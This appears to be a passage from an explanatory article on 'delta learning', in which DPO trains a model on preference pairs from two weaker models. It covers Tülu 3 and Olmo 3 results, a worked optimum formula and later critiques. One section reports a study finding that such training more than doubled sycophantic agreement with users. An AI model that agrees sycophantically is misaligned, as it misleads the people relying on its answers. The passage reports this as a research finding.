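### Learning from two weak models

Geng and colleagues call this idea the delta learning hypothesis and tested it beyond the experiment with bold headings. They first removed every response in UltraFeedback that came from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B or stronger. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to imitate the remaining preferred responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas training it with DPO on the same pairs raised the average to 64.5.

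In a stricter test, the preferred responses were the 8-billion-parameter model's own and the negatives came from the 3-billion-parameter model in the same family, so no preferred response could be better than what the model already wrote. DPO raised the average by 0.4 to 64.3, while imitation lowered it to 62.7 and DPO with the preferred and negative responses swapped lowered it to 63.2. The gain from DPO is small, but its direction matters more here than its size.

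Geng and colleagues' main comparison uses Tülu 3, an open model with published data and methods. They describe an original recipe that starts from 271,000 prompts and collects responses from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4o scores the responses, and the recipe pairs the best one with a lower-scoring one. The scoring alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but took every preferred response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every negative from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge to score them.

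| Benchmark | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Tülu before DPO | After Qwen pairs | After original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.2 | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| IFEval | 44.2 | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.2 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| MATH | 41.6 | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| HumanEval | 83.0 | 90.5 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| Average of 11 | 45.8 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

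On the first three benchmarks, the trained model outscored both the model it started from and the model that wrote its preferred responses. IFEval is the clearest case, because Qwen 3B scored seven points below Tülu's starting score. MATH is a poor example of weak supervision, because Qwen 3B scored twice as high as Tülu, so some of the gain could come from imitating Qwen 3B.

They then paired the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in every combination, which gave 21 datasets. GPT-4o rated responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. Performance after training rose with the average rating gap between the paired models until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred responses also mattered, but only up to roughly the level of the model being trained.

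Training on two of the datasets made the model worse. Both took their preferred responses from the largest Qwen model and their rejected responses from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. The probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than what it could write.

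### Why the gap can point beyond both models

This result is consistent with the formula for DPO's optimum. Suppose the model in training answers a type of question correctly 70% of the time, the larger of two weak models 60% and the smaller 40%. The odds of a correct answer are 1.5 for the larger model and 0.67 for the smaller, a ratio of 2.25. With β = 1, DPO's optimum multiplies the trained model's odds by that ratio, from 2.33 to 5.25, which raises its accuracy to 84%. Training it to imitate the larger model would lower its accuracy to 60%.

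This qualifies Pan and colleagues' claim that the preferred responses limit how good the trained model can be. Their argument assumes that the negatives come from the reference model, so the two cancel and training reduces to imitating the preferred responses. Negatives from a weaker model don't cancel, and the optimum can be better than anything in the data.

However, the formula overestimates gains in correctness. Because a network may lack the knowledge to answer, training can make it more correct only by strengthening habits that go with correct answers, such as checking each step. As in the earlier example of GPT-4o's refusals, training also strengthens every other habit that distinguishes the two models, sometimes more than the useful one.

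Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier that divides points into two classes. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its parameter vector and the correct one. Training moves the student towards the better teacher's vector and away from the worse one's. Learning succeeds, for a suitable training length, if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle u_0, u_\Delta\rangle$$

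where $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of those angles for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The vectors $u_0$ and $u_\Delta$ are the errors, meaning the parts of the student's direction and of the difference between the teachers' directions that have nothing to do with the correct answer.

Take a student with a cosine of 0.8 and teachers with 0.5 and 0.3, which correspond to accuracies of about 80%, 67% and 60%. The left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. If the errors point in random directions, the right side is typically about 0.06 with 100 dimensions and 0.006 with 10,000. The condition then holds about 88% of the time in the first case and practically always in the second. (This calculation does not come from Geng and colleagues.)

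For language models, the doubtful assumption is that errors are random. Models trained on similar text tend to make the same mistakes, and two models can differ consistently in style. More dimensions don't help if the errors are correlated.

*Decomposing the Delta* (2026), a study of reasoning, also casts doubt on the idea that the useful difference between responses is correctness. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model wrote both responses to each of 3,500 mathematics problems, and an 8-billion-parameter one trained on the pairs. Accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, regardless of whether the preferred and negative answers were right or wrong. Even preferring wrong answers to right ones helped slightly. Most of the gain must therefore come from something else in the pairs or from the training itself.

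### The recipe of Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI adopted delta learning for its own open models. *Olmo 3* (2025), their technical report, reports that further fine-tuning the reasoning model on responses from Qwen3-32B made it worse. The developers therefore used such responses as the preferred ones and paired them with the worst negatives they could find. The table compares the reasoning models before and after training on these pairs.

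| Benchmark | 7B, before DPO | 7B, after DPO | 32B, before DPO | 32B, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 37.0 | 34.4 |

Scores in mathematics, programming and chat improved, while scores on both tests of instruction following declined. Reinforcement learning later more than reversed the decline, and the developers found that it worked better after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. These results support using contrast where imitation has stopped helping. They are less informative about weak data, because Qwen3-32B was stronger than the Olmo models on most of these tests.

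The recipe can also pass on unwanted habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines DPO data for Olmo-3-7B, made up of 125,000 pairs that prefer Qwen3-32B's response to Qwen3-0.6B's, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. After DPO, the model was more than twice as likely to agree with users sycophantically. Training on the judged pairs alone led to less sycophancy than training on the Qwen pairs alone. This difference would follow from the optimum formula if the larger Qwen model agrees with users more often than the smaller one and the judge doesn't reward agreement.

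### When a fixed pair of models fails

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that such side effects are built into the method. Suppose the larger model uses a formatting mark in 80% of responses and the smaller one in 30%. Picking whichever response has the mark, and tossing a coin when both or neither have it, identifies the preferred response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this.

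Researchers kept the prompts of a dataset made for OLMo2-1B but replaced its responses with ones from pairs of models. The original responses came from many models, and a judge had ranked them. OLMo2-1B averaged 38.75% on four benchmarks before DPO. Training on the original data raised this by 4.80 points, while training on the paired data lowered it by an average of 0.14 points across several model pairs. Six other models also scored lower with responses from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B than with the original data, and about half of them scored lower than before DPO.

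The shortcuts were easy to find in the responses' length and formatting. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the preferred response was longer in 55% of pairs in the original data. The Olmo pairs had no such length bias, but formatting still distinguished their responses. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier that used only formatting separated the two sides fairly well for one pair of models and perfectly for another.

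Curci and colleagues then drew responses from nine models, which they sorted into three tiers by benchmark results, and again used no judge. The average gain over the starting model rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma2-2B. It rose slightly for a third model and not at all for Mistral 7B. More varied sources helped, but the results stayed well below those of the original data. The remaining gap must be due to the judge or the quality of the original responses.

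This conflicts with the results of Geng and colleagues, who had also tried their method on an Olmo 2 model. Their Qwen pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter version from 50.0 to 55.0, about the same as the 54.8 it reached with its original data. They also found that replacing the size rule with GPT-4o's labels made little difference, with averages of 63.4 and 62.9.

Part of the conflict may come from the choice of model pairs. Geng and colleagues used the pair that had done best in their Tülu experiment, while Curci and colleagues averaged over several. In some of those, such as Gemma 27B over Gemma 9B, both models were far stronger than the one in training, and Geng and colleagues had also seen harm from such pairs. Their strength can't explain the poor results with Qwen3-0.6B as the source of negatives. Neither group trained the other's model on the other's pairs, which would be the obvious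 next step.

The success of a released model can't settle the question either, because each recipe changes many things at once. Olmo 3 differs from Tülu 3 in its base model, prompts, response sources and later reinforcement learning, as well as in its negatives. The Index SLM recipe mixed judged samples with constructed refusals in a single run. Closed developers publish little about how they choose negatives, so outsiders can't tell whether the strongest models use similar recipes.
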